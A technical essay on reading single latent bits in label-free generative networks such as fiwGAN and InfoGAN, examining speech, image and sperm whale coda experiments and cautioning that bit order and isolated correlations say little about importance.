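# Reading single bits of a latent code learned without labels: which bit carries a property, why others share it, and why bit order says nothing about importance

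## What latent bits are and how a network gives them meaning without labels

A generative network is a neural network that turns a list of input numbers into data, such as an image or a second of sound. Some of those numbers are noise, which makes each output differ from the last. Others form the latent code, the part of the input meant to carry information about the output. An entry of the code that takes only two values during training is a latent bit, and its bit index is its position in the code (bit 0, bit 1 and so on). Training determines what each bit stands for, without anyone specifying it. An investigator can then change one bit at a time and measure how the output changes.

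This approach is appealing partly because it might work on data nobody understands. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained such a network on sperm whale calls and concluded that bit 1 mainly controls the number of clicks in a call. But a second bit also affects that number, and in a separately trained network the number was tied to bit 0. How much we can conclude from such a finding depends on how the bit acquired its meaning.

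### The three networks of fiwGAN

The whale study used fiwGAN, an architecture for raw audio that Beguš introduced in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (2020) to model word learning. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces data and a second scores how real the data look. fiwGAN adds a third network, an idea from *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016). In one experiment, Beguš trained it on 5,165 recordings of eight English words (*ask, carry, dark, greasy, like, suit, water, year*), cut from a corpus with more than 600 speakers.

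The generator receives 100 numbers and never a recording. Three of the numbers are bits, set at random to 0 or 1, and the other 97 are noise values between −1 and 1. Five convolutional layers turn all 100 into 16,384 numbers, which play as about one second of sound.

The discriminator receives both recordings and generated sounds and gives each a score for realness. The gap between the average scores estimates how far the generated sounds, taken together, lie from the real ones. (The technical name for this measure is the Wasserstein distance.)

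The Q-network receives only generated sounds, not recordings or the bits used to generate the sounds. Its layers match the discriminator's except for the last, which has one node per bit. Each node outputs the probability that its bit was 1.

Each training cycle starts with five updates to the discriminator. The generator then gets one update to raise the discriminator's realness scores for its sounds. Finally, a joint update to the generator and the Q-network brings the Q-network's estimates closer to the true bits. This joint update gives the bits meaning because it changes the generator as well as the Q-network. If the sounds for the codes 011 and 010 are hard to tell apart, the update makes them more distinct.

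The network never receives word labels, though Beguš acknowledges some human help. People had already cut the speech into words, and he chose three bits to get 2³ = 8 codes for eight words.

### What the objective rewards

The cycle carries out the following optimisation, in which G is the generator, D the discriminator and Q the Q-network:

$$\min_{G,Q}\;\max_{D}\;\; V_{WGAN}(D,G)-\lambda L_I(G,Q)$$

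The term $V_{WGAN}$ is the average score that D gives to real recordings minus the average score it gives to generated ones. Updates to D widen this gap and updates to G narrow it. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. Beguš also adds a penalty on the discriminator's gradients, which improves training and does not involve the code.

That second term, $L_I$, stands in for mutual information, the amount by which hearing the sound $x$ reduces uncertainty about the code $c$:

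$$I(c;x)=H(c)-H(c\mid x)$$

Here $H(c)$ is the uncertainty before hearing the sound. For three fair coin flips it is 3 bits. The remaining uncertainty $H(c\mid x)$ is the awkward part, since computing it requires the true probability of every code given a sound, and nobody has that. Chen and colleagues put Q's estimate in its place:

$$L_I(G,Q)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(c\mid x)\right]+H(c)$$

To compute $L_I$, we draw some bits, generate a sound from them, and take the logarithm of the probability that Q assigns to the bits drawn. We average this logarithm over many draws and add the constant $H(c)$. The result falls short of the true mutual information by the average divergence between Q's probabilities and the correct ones. That divergence is never negative, so $L_I$ is a lower bound, and it equals the mutual information when Q's probabilities are correct.

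With logarithms to base 2, a Q-network that gives every bit a probability of one half scores −3 + 3 = 0. One that always gives probability 0.9 to the correct value of each bit scores about 2.54. One that always gives probability 1 to the correct values of all three bits scores 3, the maximum for any generator.

Without this term the code may have no effect, because a plain GAN can produce realistic data with the same distribution whatever the code is. Chen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a single ten-way code. With the term, $L_I$ quickly rose to its maximum of about 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), while the plain GAN's images carried little information about the code.

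The objective forces the generator to use the bits, but neither term refers to words, clicks, vowels or any other property. $V_{WGAN}$ concerns realism, and $L_I$ depends only on whether Q can recover the bits. A generator in which bit 0 adds an [s] and one in which bit 0 lengthens the vowel get the same $L_I$, provided that Q can detect both equally well. Neither term refers to a bit's position either, so the order of the bits is arbitrary. Beguš grants that the generator could in principle tie any acoustic property to the code, but argues that properties other than word identity would be harder to retrieve. That seems a fair description of the training pressure, which favours whatever a convolutional network can recover easily without the sound becoming unrealistic. The objective does not measure whether those properties matter to a speaker or a whale.

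The objective also doesn't require each bit to control a separate property. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, point out that a fully entangled code can still have maximal mutual information with the output. Suppose, for example, that two bits control two audible properties, an initial [s] and a long vowel. In a plain arrangement, bit 0 controls the [s] and bit 1 controls the vowel. In a scrambled arrangement, bit 1 still controls the vowel, but the [s] appears only when the two bits differ. Q can recover both bits in either arrangement, because the vowel determines bit 1 and the [s] then determines bit 0. Both arrangements therefore reach the maximum of 2 bits, but in the scrambled one, flipping bit 1 changes both the vowel and the [s].

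Trained networks often look tidier than they need to, plausibly because Q's last layer gives each bit its own probability. Q therefore cannot represent that two bits differ while leaving open which of them is 1. Suppose the vowel is inaudible in some outputs. Under the plain arrangement, the [s] still reveals bit 0, so those outputs contribute 1 bit to the average. Under the scrambled arrangement, the [s] reveals only whether the bits differ, so Q can do no better than give each bit a probability of one half, and those outputs contribute nothing. Noise therefore lowers the average more under the scrambled arrangement.

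In *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2019) argue more generally that estimating each code entry separately is an overlooked reason why such networks disentangle. When they allowed correlated estimates, three versions of the variational autoencoder (another family of generative networks) became more entangled on three image datasets, and the digits from an InfoGAN visibly showed a similar effect. Lin and colleagues tried something close to this and saw their disentanglement score drop to 0.2, the lowest value possible with five code entries, but their training run also broke down numerically, so that result is weak evidence by itself. Both teams worked with continuous estimates rather than bits. There seems to be good evidence that such networks tend to learn disentangled codes, but not that they always will.

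### Two ways for a code to be entangled

A latent code is disentangled when each property has its own latent variable and each variable controls one property. A code can fail to be disentangled in two ways. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much each property changes, from 0 to 1, when one bit flips and everything else stays the same.

| | Amount of [s] noise | Vowel length | Pitch |
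|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bit 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bit 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The row for bit 1 has two entries because that bit controls both the vowel and the pitch, so nobody can use it to change the vowel without also changing the pitch. The column for [s] has two entries because bits 0 and 2 both control [s], and neither controls anything else. The property sits mainly in one of these bits, but the other also carries some of it.

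The literature has too many names for this. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call a code modular if its rows are clean and compact if its columns are. Other authors use "disentanglement" for clean rows alone and "completeness" for clean columns, which is the usage of Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They score a row by rescaling its entries to sum to 1 and computing

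$$D_i = 1+\sum_j R_{ij}\log R_{ij}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the share of property $j$ in row $i$. The score for a column, $C_j$, has the same form with the sum running down the column. With logarithms to base 3, so that an even spread scores 0, bit 1 in the table gets about 0.38 and the [s] column about 0.44. All the other rows and columns get 1.

These scores are not interchangeable. Ridgeway and Mozer measure modularity by how far a row departs from an ideal row with a single entry. Their formula takes mutual informations as inputs, but the same arithmetic applied to the same row for bit 1 gives about 0.72. The measures are still used. *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on pretraining for embodied agents, reports modularity and a column measure, the gap between the most informative unit and the second most informative. A small gap means that a factor's information is "smeared across multiple units".

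Researchers broadly agree that clean rows are desirable, but they disagree about columns. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of the metrics, describes this disagreement, and *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) explicitly allows a single factor to occupy several dimensions. Ridgeway and Mozer give the standard example, an object's orientation. It runs from 0 to 360 degrees, and a single number for it jumps at the point where the circle closes. Two numbers, the sine and the cosine, represent the circle without a jump, but they fail the test of compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer also object to compactness because a network that may store a property redundantly has many equivalent solutions, which makes training less likely to get stuck. The circle argument has little force for a yes-or-no property such as the presence of [s], but the redundancy argument applies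 equally to bits.

In real networks, too, one of the two failures can occur without the other. Mueller and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a few active entries from a large learned list of features. Using sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, they tested which features help a classifier guess each concept. Most features tracked one concept, but recovering a concept fully generally took about ten features. When they instead set features to high values and watched the model's later layers, they found that features also affected other concepts. They divided each feature's effect on its own concept by its summed effects on the others, and the averages ran from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and types of autoencoder. For the average feature, the side effects together were therefore larger than the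 intended effect, though the most selective single feature reached 1.29. A feature that predicts a property well may therefore be a poor way to control it, so a claim that a variable controls a property needs evidence from setting that variable. This evidence is easy to get for a generator's input bits.

### Three senses of importance

People who find a bit with a clear meaning are quick to call it important. The word has at least three senses here:

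1. **Effect on a chosen property.** How much does the number of clicks, or the amount of [s] noise, change when the bit changes? This is an entry in the table, and it depends on which property the investigator decided to measure.
2. **Information carried about the data.** How much does the output reveal about the bit, and the bit about the output? For a fair two-valued bit the ceiling is 1 bit.
3. **Loss when the bit is removed.** How much worse does some task go without it, be it reconstructing the data or predicting which word came out?

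The bit that most affects a particular sound need not be the one that matters most for telling words apart, and in the eight-word experiment the two differ. Beguš generated 800 sounds, 100 for each code, with every bit set to 0 or 2 (2 is above the values used in training), and had them transcribed. Bit 0, which he labels φ₁, had the largest effect on whether an [s]-like noise appeared. He also fitted a statistical model that predicts the word from the three bits, then dropped each bit in turn. The model's Akaike information criterion (lower is better) was 2135.5 with all three bits, 2527.2 without bit 0, 2413.0 without bit 1 and 2773.3 without bit 2, so bit 2 mattered most for telling the words apart.

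Importance can also mean how much information a bit carries about the output. If training succeeds completely and Q recovers every bit with certainty, each fair bit carries exactly 1 bit of information, so all of them tie. The training objective pushes towards this tie. Ranking bits by importance therefore requires using one of the other two senses and naming the property or task.

### What "bit 1 controls X" could mean

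At its most modest, "bit 1 controls X" means that flipping bit 1 in one trained network changes X on average. A single cell in a table of bits (rows) against properties (columns) can establish that. People usually also take the claim to mean that bit 1 changes nothing else, which requires checking the whole row, or that no other bit changes X, which requires checking the whole column. They may also expect a second network, trained from scratch on the same recordings, to give X its own bit, but no table from one network can show that. If the recordings are of whales, they may also conclude that X matters to the animals. The training objective by itself guarantees none of these conclusions, so each needs further evidence.

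## The case that single bits can be read: evidence from speech and images

The case for reading single bits, which the whale result also relies on, starts from the small number of values a short code can take. Three bits give eight codes, and the Q-network has to recover every bit from about a second of noisy sound. Its node for bit 0 must give the same answer for all four codes that share a value of that bit. This is easiest when the sounds for those four codes share a distinctive property that the other four lack, such as the hiss of an [s]. Training rewards easy recovery, so each bit should come to control such a property. A bit would then resemble the features linguists use to describe speech sounds (nasal or not, voiced or not), although nobody would have chosen the property in advance.

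This argument predicts what training will tend to produce. How often it does so is a matter for experiments.

### InfoGAN's image codes

The early evidence came from images. Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN on handwritten digits without labels, giving it one ten-way code entry and two continuous ones. The ten-way entry came to select the digit. When they matched each of its categories to a digit, it classified digits with a 5% error rate. One continuous entry controlled the digit's slant and the other its width. On 200,000 celebrity photographs, they used ten ten-way entries, and changing single entries altered the direction of the face, the presence of glasses, the hairstyle or the expression.

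None of these entries is a bit, and apart from the 5% figure, the only evidence for what they control is example images. For two further datasets, of faces and chairs rendered in 3D, Chen and colleagues trained the model five times and showed, for each property, the run that looked most like earlier results obtained with labels. They also used different training settings for pose, elevation and lighting. The results show that one code entry can come to control a recognisable property without labels, but not how often this happens in an ordinary run.

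### Eight words in three bits

The eight-word experiment by Beguš used actual bits, and the table below combines his raw counts for the 100 sounds he generated from each code. Each code lists bits 0, 1 and 2 in that order. A 1 means the bit was on, although the value he used for "on" was 2. Where he gives no total for [s]-like noise, the last column gives a minimum, which is the number of outputs transcribed as *ask*, *greasy* or *suit*.

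| Code | Word assigned to it | Outputs with that word | Outputs with [s]-like noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | *like* (weakly) | 17 | 43 |
| 001 | *carry* | 47 | 41 |
| 010 | *water* | 32 | 1 |
| 011 | *year* | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | *greasy* | 47 | at least 66 |
| 101 | *suit* | 46 | at least 46 |
| 110 | *ask* | 61 | at least 83 |
| 111 | *dark* | 54 | 35 |

Six words each have their own code, which produces the word 46% to 61% of the time, with a mean of 50.8%. If the code had no effect, each word would make up roughly an eighth of every code's outputs. The results for the other two words are less clear. Code 010 gives *like* slightly more often than *water*, and 000 gives no word more than 17 times.

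Packing words into bits has a disadvantage compared with ciwGAN, the sister architecture, where each word has its own code entry and only one entry is on at a time. With ten words, nine reached success rates between 39% and 99% in ciwGAN.

Beguš compared models that predict the word, using the Akaike information criterion (lower is better). A model without the code scored 3409.7 and one that treats the eight codes as separate categories scored 2038.5, so the code clearly helps predict the word. The model described earlier, in which the three bits contribute independently, scored 2135.5. That is 97 points worse than treating the codes separately, which indicates that a bit's effect on the word depends partly on the other bits.

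Bit 2 matters most for telling the words apart, as the raw counts show. It was off in all 234 occurrences of *ask*, *greasy* and *like*. It was on in all 88 occurrences of *suit*, 62 of 64 of *dark*, and 76 of 79 of *carry*. This split is about as clean as any in the experiment, but Beguš gives bit 2 no phonetic meaning and instead interprets bit 0.

### Does bit 0 encode [s]?

Three of the eight words, *ask* (110), *greasy* (100) and *suit* (101), contain an [s], and all three have bit 0 on. The only other word with bit 0 on is *dark*, which has no [s] in its standard pronunciation. But Beguš found [s]-like noise on the final [k] in about 27% of the first 100 recordings of *dark*, probably because the speakers often said *dark* just before *suit*. He therefore counts *dark* as a fourth word with [s] and proposes that bit 0 encodes [s].

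The most modest version of the claim holds. Switching bit 0 on raises the share of outputs that contain [s]-like noise from 21% (85 of 400) to at least 57% (at least 230 of 400).

All three bits, not just bit 0, were significant predictors of [s]-like noise in Beguš's regression. The regression had no interaction terms, but the table suggests a strong interaction between bits 0 and 1. When bit 0 is off, 84 of 200 outputs have the noise with bit 1 off, but only 1 of 200 has it with bit 1 on. When bit 0 is on, the noise is common either way (at least 112 and 118 of 200). A closer description of this network is that [s]-like noise is common unless bit 0 is off and bit 1 is on.

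Beguš's explanation for the 41 noisy outputs with bit 0 off seems to concern the wrong code. He points out that a few recordings of *year*, whose code is 011, start with a "sh" sound, but his list of counts puts the 41 outputs under 001. His raw counts show that the list is right, because 001 produced *suit* 23 times and so cannot be a code with at most one [s]-like output. More than half of the 41 outputs are therefore a word with a genuine [s], produced with the supposed [s] bit off.

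There is also the question of whether training organised bit 0 around [s] at all. Suppose it had handed out the eight codes to the eight words at random. Some bit would still correlate with [s], and flipping that bit would still change how often an [s] occurs. Beguš estimates how easily this could produce the pattern he found. There are 70 ways to choose four codes out of eight for the four words with [s]. In six of them the four codes share a value on one bit, since there are three bits with two values each:

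$$\frac{3\times 2}{\binom{8}{4}}=\frac{6}{70}\approx 8.6\%$$

This figure depends on counting *dark*. Without it, three codes have to share a value on some bit. Each of the six groups of four codes contains four different sets of three, and no set of three belongs to two groups, so the chance is

$$\frac{6\times 4}{\binom{8}{3}}=\frac{24}{56}\approx 43\%$$

A coincidence with a 43% probability is not evidence. The argument for counting *dark* also depends on a noise that most recordings of the word lack.

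Even 8.6% is too low, because Beguš picked the property after seeing the codes. Any sound that occurs in about half of the eight words could have served. If he would have accepted any of five such properties, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would fit a bit by accident would be about 36%. Other patterns are easy to find. For example, [k] occurs in *ask*, *carry*, *dark* and *like*, whose codes are 110, 001, 111 and 000. Bits 0 and 1 match in all four codes and differ in the codes of the other four words. If we accept the weak link between 000 and *like*, this fit is also perfect, and [k] would be a scrambled property that no single bit carries. Nobody has proposed that reading, and the pattern may well be an accident.

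Beguš accepts that his pattern could be due to chance, and relies more on the new words the network produced. Of the outputs for 111, the code for *dark*, 35 contained an [s]. Some of these were *suit*, but others sounded like *start* or *sart*, although no word in the training data contains [st]. He interprets these new words as *dark* with an [s] added, which would mean that the network can treat [s] as a separate unit. But *dark* ends in [k], while *start* and *sart* end in [t], as *suit* does. A blend of the whole words *dark* and *suit* would explain both the initial [s] and the final [t]. The same code also produced *suit* itself 19 times.

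A follow-up gives better evidence, because the earlier study had already singled out the property to test. Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously*, trained a new three-bit network on a partly different set of eight words. They then ran its Q-network on 1,067 unseen recordings of real speech and examined the bits it output for words with an [s] or "sh" sound, again counting *dark*. When bit 2 was on, the odds that the word had such a sound were about 12 times lower. For bit 0 the factor was about 1.6, and bit 1 had no significant effect. So a single bit can follow [s] quite closely, though here it was a different bit from the one in the earlier study, and the sound went with its "off" value.

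### Why larger vocabularies spread a property over several bits

A single bit can completely determine a property only if that property occurs in about half of the data. Training sets each bit to 1 in half of all outputs, and the outputs have to resemble the recordings. If a bit completely determined whether a word starts with [k], half of the generated words would start with [k], and the discriminator could easily distinguish them from real speech. In a set of eight words, [s] comes close to the required frequency, but hardly any individual sound does in a realistic vocabulary.

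Beguš also trained a 13-bit network on the whole of TIMIT, the speech corpus from which the eight words came. TIMIT has 54,378 recorded words, of which about 6,229 are distinct, and 13 bits give 8,192 possible codes. He chose 70 codes and listened to the network's outputs, this time with bits at or just above their training values. For 29 codes (41%) he mostly heard one clearly recognisable word. Another 27 gave a consistent sequence of sounds that he couldn't assign to a word, such as [sp] followed by a vowel, and 14 gave nothing clear. Six common words had more than one code. The codes for *we*, *the*, *dirty*, *that* and *let* came in pairs that differed in only one or two bits, so neighbouring codes tend to sound alike.

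Initial [k] occurred reliably in six of the 70 codes. All six had bits 4, 5 and 6 on and bit 11 off, and every code Beguš tested with those values had the [k]. The words varied (*culture*, *quite*, *color*). Six codes drawn at random would agree on four or more of the 13 bits less than once in a thousand draws, which makes this pattern harder to dismiss as luck than the [s] bit. But Beguš selected the codes himself and was the only listener, so that probability is only a rough guide.

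A four-bit pattern covers one code in sixteen, a far more plausible share for initial [k] than the half that a single bit covers. Beguš and Zhou also found a sound tied to a combination of bits in a nine-bit network trained on 508 words from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks. About 54 of the words, roughly one in nine, start with [s], and initial [s] was associated with bits 1, 2 and 4 all being off. Fixing three bits leaves 2⁶ = 64 codes, about enough for 54 words. Of the unseen recordings that the Q-network classified with all three bits off, 47.9% started with [s], compared with 5.0% of those with all three on.

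They also tested the generator directly. In 20 trials, they raised the three bits together from 0 and held every other input constant. In 11 trials, an initial [s] was present at 0 and disappeared as the values rose, and in about eight of those the first consonant was the only major change. This is the best causal evidence in the speech work that part of a code can control one sound without changing the rest of the word. However, the test changed three bits rather than one, and the effect didn't appear in nine trials.

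So the efficiency argument for readable bits seems to hold in a modified form. A short code picks up properties that are easy to hear, but the number of bits needed to encode a property depends partly on how rare it is. Looking at one bit at a time will show only part of a property like initial [k].

### How much of the speech evidence concerns the code

The networks' weights provide some support. The generator's first layer has a separate set of 16,384 weights for each of its 100 inputs. It multiplies each set by the input's value and adds the results. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, passed each input's weights alone through the remaining layers. Their network had nine words and nine code entries, one per word. Each code entry's weights produced a different word, while the noise inputs with the largest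 weights produced no recognisable words. The code entries also had larger weights on average than the noise inputs. The code therefore appears to carry word identity. Because every word had its own entry, the experiment couldn't test whether a bit shared by several words would have its own meaning.

Single variables outside the code are harder to interpret. Chen and Elsner (2023), in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, tested whether one latent variable controls one speech feature, using nasal sounds in English and French. In the English network, seven variables correlated strongly with nasal consonants, but only two of them clearly changed those consonants when varied. Seven variables also correlated with nasal vowels, but varying them changed the vowels in no regular way. Chen and Elsner conclude that several variables jointly control a feature.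 The variables they varied were continuous noise inputs, which the Q-network does not have to recover, so nothing in training pushes each one towards a property of its own. Their result is therefore a good reason not to read a meaning into a noise input that only correlates with a property, but it is weaker evidence against reading single code bits.

Code entries don't always capture the property the investigator intended. In *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, Schenck and Beguš (2025) gave ciwGAN a four-way code, hoping it would learn the four tones of Mandarin, the pitch patterns that distinguish otherwise identical syllables. They trained one network on male speakers, one on female speakers and one on both. In all three, pitch differed between the code settings with p < 0.001. But the code explained only 12% of the variation in pitch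 in the male network and about 2% in each of the others, compared with about 27% for the true tones in the real recordings. With 9,840 outputs per network, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so the size of an effect is much better evidence than its p-value that a code entry carries a property.

A network can also learn a pattern without anyone finding a bit that carries it. In *Deciphering Assamese Vowel Harmony with Featural InfoWaveGAN*, Barman, Mahanta and Sharma (2024) trained a seven-bit fiwGAN on 4,789 recordings of 82 Assamese words. In Assamese, an [i] or [u] late in a word changes the pronunciation of the vowels before it. They generated 100 sounds and analysed the 64 that were clear enough. Some were new words, such as *debeku*, that followed the rule across several syllables, while in others only the nearest vowel changed, which the language doesn't allow. A regression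 on the generated vowels confirmed that a following [i] affected the vowel before it. Barman and colleagues report no effect of any individual bit, so their study is not evidence that fiwGAN's bits can be read.

### A 256-bit code for photographs

The most recent argument for meaningful bits comes from image recognition. In *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication*, Zaher, Moummad and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the labels. The network has two copies, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Each copy receives a differently cropped and recoloured version of the same photograph. The teacher turns its version into 256 bits, and the student has to predict each bit from its own version. A second term in the training objective rewards codes that vary widely between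 photographs.

Zaher and colleagues make the strongest form of the efficiency argument. A 256-bit message has a fixed capacity, and two bits that always agree waste some of it, so training should push the bits to carry different information. Their measurements support this. The average bit has an entropy of about 0.9, where 1 would mean that it is on for exactly half of the photographs. Eight neighbouring bits together have an entropy of about 7.1, close to the 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 they would have if they were independent, so the bits within a block overlap very little.

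Bits can be independent without being meaningful, though. In the scrambled arrangement described earlier, where an [s] appears only when two bits differ, the two bits are independent and waste no capacity. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect few duplicates, but not to expect that each bit will match something people have a word for.

For images, Zaher and colleagues rely on examples. They show photographs from two classes, *tench* (a fish) and *French horn*, sorted by the value of bit 0. The photographs include people when the bit is 0 and show the fish or the instrument without people when it is 1. They present similar sets for bits 2, 17 and 121, with three classes each.

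The examples rule out the possibility that bit 0 just identifies a class, because both values occur within each class and the division looks similar in both classes. They also suggest a testable hypothesis. They can't provide an error rate, since a grid of pictures doesn't show how many of ImageNet's other photographs break the rule. They also can't separate the presence of people from whatever tends to accompany it. Zaher and colleagues describe the division both as people versus no people and as objects in a scene versus objects on their own. Finally, the examples don't show whether other bits among the 256 respond to people as well.

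Selection matters here as it did for [s]. If 256 bits were random coin flips, the chance that at least one of them would perfectly separate six photographs with people from six without would be about 12%. If any of ten different properties counted, the chance would rise to about 71%. Bit 0 may well track people better than chance, but testing this would require labeling a large random sample of photographs for people and counting how often the bit agrees with the labels.

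Zaher and colleagues measured how much the bits matter for finding other photographs of the same class. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the full 256-bit code scored 47.59. With 128 bits the score was 45.97, with 64 it was 43.73 and with 32 it was 40.35, so an eighth of the bits keeps about 85% of the performance. They conclude that the useful information is spread across the code and doesn't depend on a few bits. The average bit is therefore nearly dispensable for this task, since going from 256 bits to 128 lowers the score by about 0.013 points per bit removed. A bit could have a clear meaning, such as the presence of people, and still be unimportant for this task.

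These bits also differ from fiwGAN's because they are outputs of a recognition network. Changing one doesn't change any photograph, so we can't use the most direct test of a generator's bits, which is to change a bit and see how the output changes. The nearest equivalent would be to remove the angler holding the tench from the photographs, keep the background, and check whether bit 0 switches from 0 to 1.

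## The sperm whale experiment: one bit for the number of clicks, and a second bit that shares it

If investigators suspect that a bit in a speech code carries [s], they can check which words contain the sound. They can't do this with whale calls, because nobody knows what the calls mean or even which of their properties could carry meaning. Beguš and colleagues therefore use the network to generate hypotheses. fiwGAN had learned to encode words and some speech sounds without labels, so they expect the same architecture to encode meaningful properties of whale calls. They also argue that a short code can hold little information, so a property that closely matches one bit is probably very important for generating convincing calls. But a property that the Q-network detects easily may not matter to whales.

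### 2,209 codas of five types

Sperm whales communicate in codas, which are series of clicks lasting less than two seconds. Biologists sort codas into types by the number of clicks and their timing. A 5R1 coda, for example, has five regularly spaced clicks, while a 1+1+3 coda starts with two widely spaced clicks and ends with three close together. The experiment's recordings come from the Dominica Sperm Whale Project, whose researchers attached sound recorders to whales off Dominica between 2014 and 2018. Nearly all are of one clan, whose dialect has about 22 coda types.

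Beguš and colleagues kept only the five most common coda types (1+1+3, 4R2, 5R1, 5R2 and 5R3) because the others were too rare. They also left out many recordings in which the codas of several whales overlapped, which left 2,209 codas. They added a random stretch of silence before each one because every recording would otherwise have started with a click.

Judging by the names of the five types, every coda in the training set has four or five clicks, so the recordings vary little in the number of clicks, the property at the center of the study's main result. The types also give no evidence that more clicks go with more regular timing, since the only four-click type is regular and the only irregular type has five clicks. Beguš and colleagues saw the limited range of types as an advantage because it let them test whether the network would produce types it hadn't been trained on.

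Five of the generator's 100 inputs are bits, and its outputs last about two seconds. Five bits give 32 codes, many more than the five coda types, so a bit can describe one aspect of a coda rather than a whole type. Training ran for 15,000 epochs and took about three days on one graphics card, according to Ecosyste.ms' *approaching-an-unknown-communication-system*, an index page that reproduces the notes to the study's code. The main results come from the network at epoch 14,600.

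### The values the bits took in training

fiwGAN's bits have two values, yet Beguš and colleagues give the training range as −1 to 1. In the original program, which Beguš released in 2020 as *fiwGAN ciwGAN*, only the noise values span that range, and the bits are always 0 or 1.

The whale network ran on a later version of the program, written for a different software library. Ecosyste.ms' *ciwganfiwgan-pytorch* reproduces that version's notes, which describe it as an implementation of the same architecture and link to the original code. Beguš and colleagues also describe the whale network's bits as Bernoulli variables, which are either 0 or 1. So the network almost certainly never received a bit set to −1 or 0.5 during training.

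They start their experiments at −1 and use it as the baseline for many comparisons. They observe that the output emerges from pure noise at about this setting and that lower settings of any bit mostly produce noise, which is unsurprising because the generator had never received such values. A comparison between −1 and 1 therefore mixes the change from noise to a recognisable coda with the change from the bit being off to being on, and only the second change reflects what the generator learned to do with the bit.

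### An experiment on the generator

Beguš and colleagues treat the generator as the subject of a drug trial. The noise vector (the list of 95 noise values) plays the part of the patient, and the setting of a bit, written $t$, is the dose. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector at random.
2. Set one bit to $t$ and the other four to 0, and generate a sound.
3. Measure a property of the sound, such as the number of clicks, with an algorithm.
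4. Keep the noise vector and repeat with other values of $t$, from −1 to 12.5 in 22 steps of about 0.614.
5. Do all of this for 2,500 noise vectors and for each of the five bits.

This takes more than a quarter of a million sounds for each set of measurements. Every noise vector is tested at every setting of the bit, so a difference between two settings must come from the bit. A clinical trial can't make this comparison, because each patient receives one dose and nobody can observe what another dose would have done to the same person. Beguš and colleagues point out that this is causation inside the network and that they make no claims about what causes behaviour in whales.

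They call the method causal disentanglement with extreme values. The extreme values are the settings above 1, where they argue that a bit's main effect comes to dominate its side effects. They stopped at 12.5 because the sounds become noisier as $t$ rises and they wanted consistent measurements.

Two estimates summarise the results. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome at setting $t$ minus the mean outcome at a baseline setting $t_0$:

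$$\tau(t)=\overline{Y}(t)-\overline{Y}(t_0)$$

Here $\overline{Y}(t)$ is the mean of $Y_i(t)$, the property measured in the sound from noise vector $i$ at setting $t$, over all $N$ = 2,500 noise vectors. The incremental effect is the change in the outcome per unit of $t$ when $t$ rises by a small step. Averaged over all noise vectors and all $K$ steps, it is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{Y_i(t_k)-Y_i(t_{k-1})}{t_k-t_{k-1}}$$

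The table below gives invented click counts for three noise vectors at three settings of one bit.

| | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise vector A | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Noise vector B | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Noise vector C | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 4.67 | 5.67 |

With $t=1$ as the baseline, the average treatment effect at $t=3$ is 5.67 − 4.33 = 1.33 clicks. With $t=2$ as the baseline, it is 1.00. The incremental effect is 0.33 clicks from $t=1$ to $t=2$ and 1.00 from $t=2$ to $t=3$, an average of 0.67 clicks per unit of $t$.

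Beguš and colleagues use the incremental effect because it needs no baseline, and a bit has no obvious natural baseline. But when the steps are equal, the means in between cancel out, so the average incremental effect is always the difference between the last and first means divided by the distance between their settings. Here that is 1.33 divided by 2, or 0.67. The average therefore depends on where the range starts, which here is at −1, in the noise.

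The two estimates can therefore hardly disagree. In the preprint, Beguš and colleagues treat agreement among their estimators as a further check because, they say, none derives directly from another. That seems mistaken for these two. The incremental effect at each setting is just the slope of the average-treatment-effect curve, so both describe the same measurements.

The spacing of the settings also makes the summary numbers a limited guide to ordinary use of the code. The settings rise in equal steps from −1 to about −0.39, 0.23 and 0.84, and every later setting is above 1. An average over the whole range therefore mostly reflects settings that the generator never received in training.

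### Bit 1 and the number of clicks

Beguš and colleagues counted clicks by filtering each sound to between 2 and 16 kHz and finding peaks at least 40 milliseconds apart and at least 0.4 times as high as the highest one. Over the whole range, raising bit 1 by one unit added 0.096 clicks on average. Raising any of the other four bits by one unit removed between 0.007 and 0.046 clicks on average.

Multiplying these rates by the width of the range, 13.5, gives the total changes. Bit 1 adds about 1.3 clicks between −1 and 12.5, and none of the other bits removes more than about 0.6. Bit 1 clearly differs from the others, but the average change it produces is only slightly larger than the difference between a four-click and a five-click coda.

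The shape of the curves is the main reason for assigning the number of clicks to bit 1. Between −1 and 1, all the bits affect the number, and Beguš and colleagues describe them as highly entangled. Above 1, the effect of bit 1 keeps growing while the others level off, with bits 0, 2 and 4 at roughly the same value and bit 3 at a different one. Beguš and colleagues conclude that bit 1 is the main carrier of the number of clicks and that bit 3 retains an effect on it.

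Bit 1 also stands out for its effect on how much the number of clicks varies across noise vectors, so Beguš and colleagues say that it encodes the range of clicks. Setting the bit to a given value does not produce a particular number of clicks.

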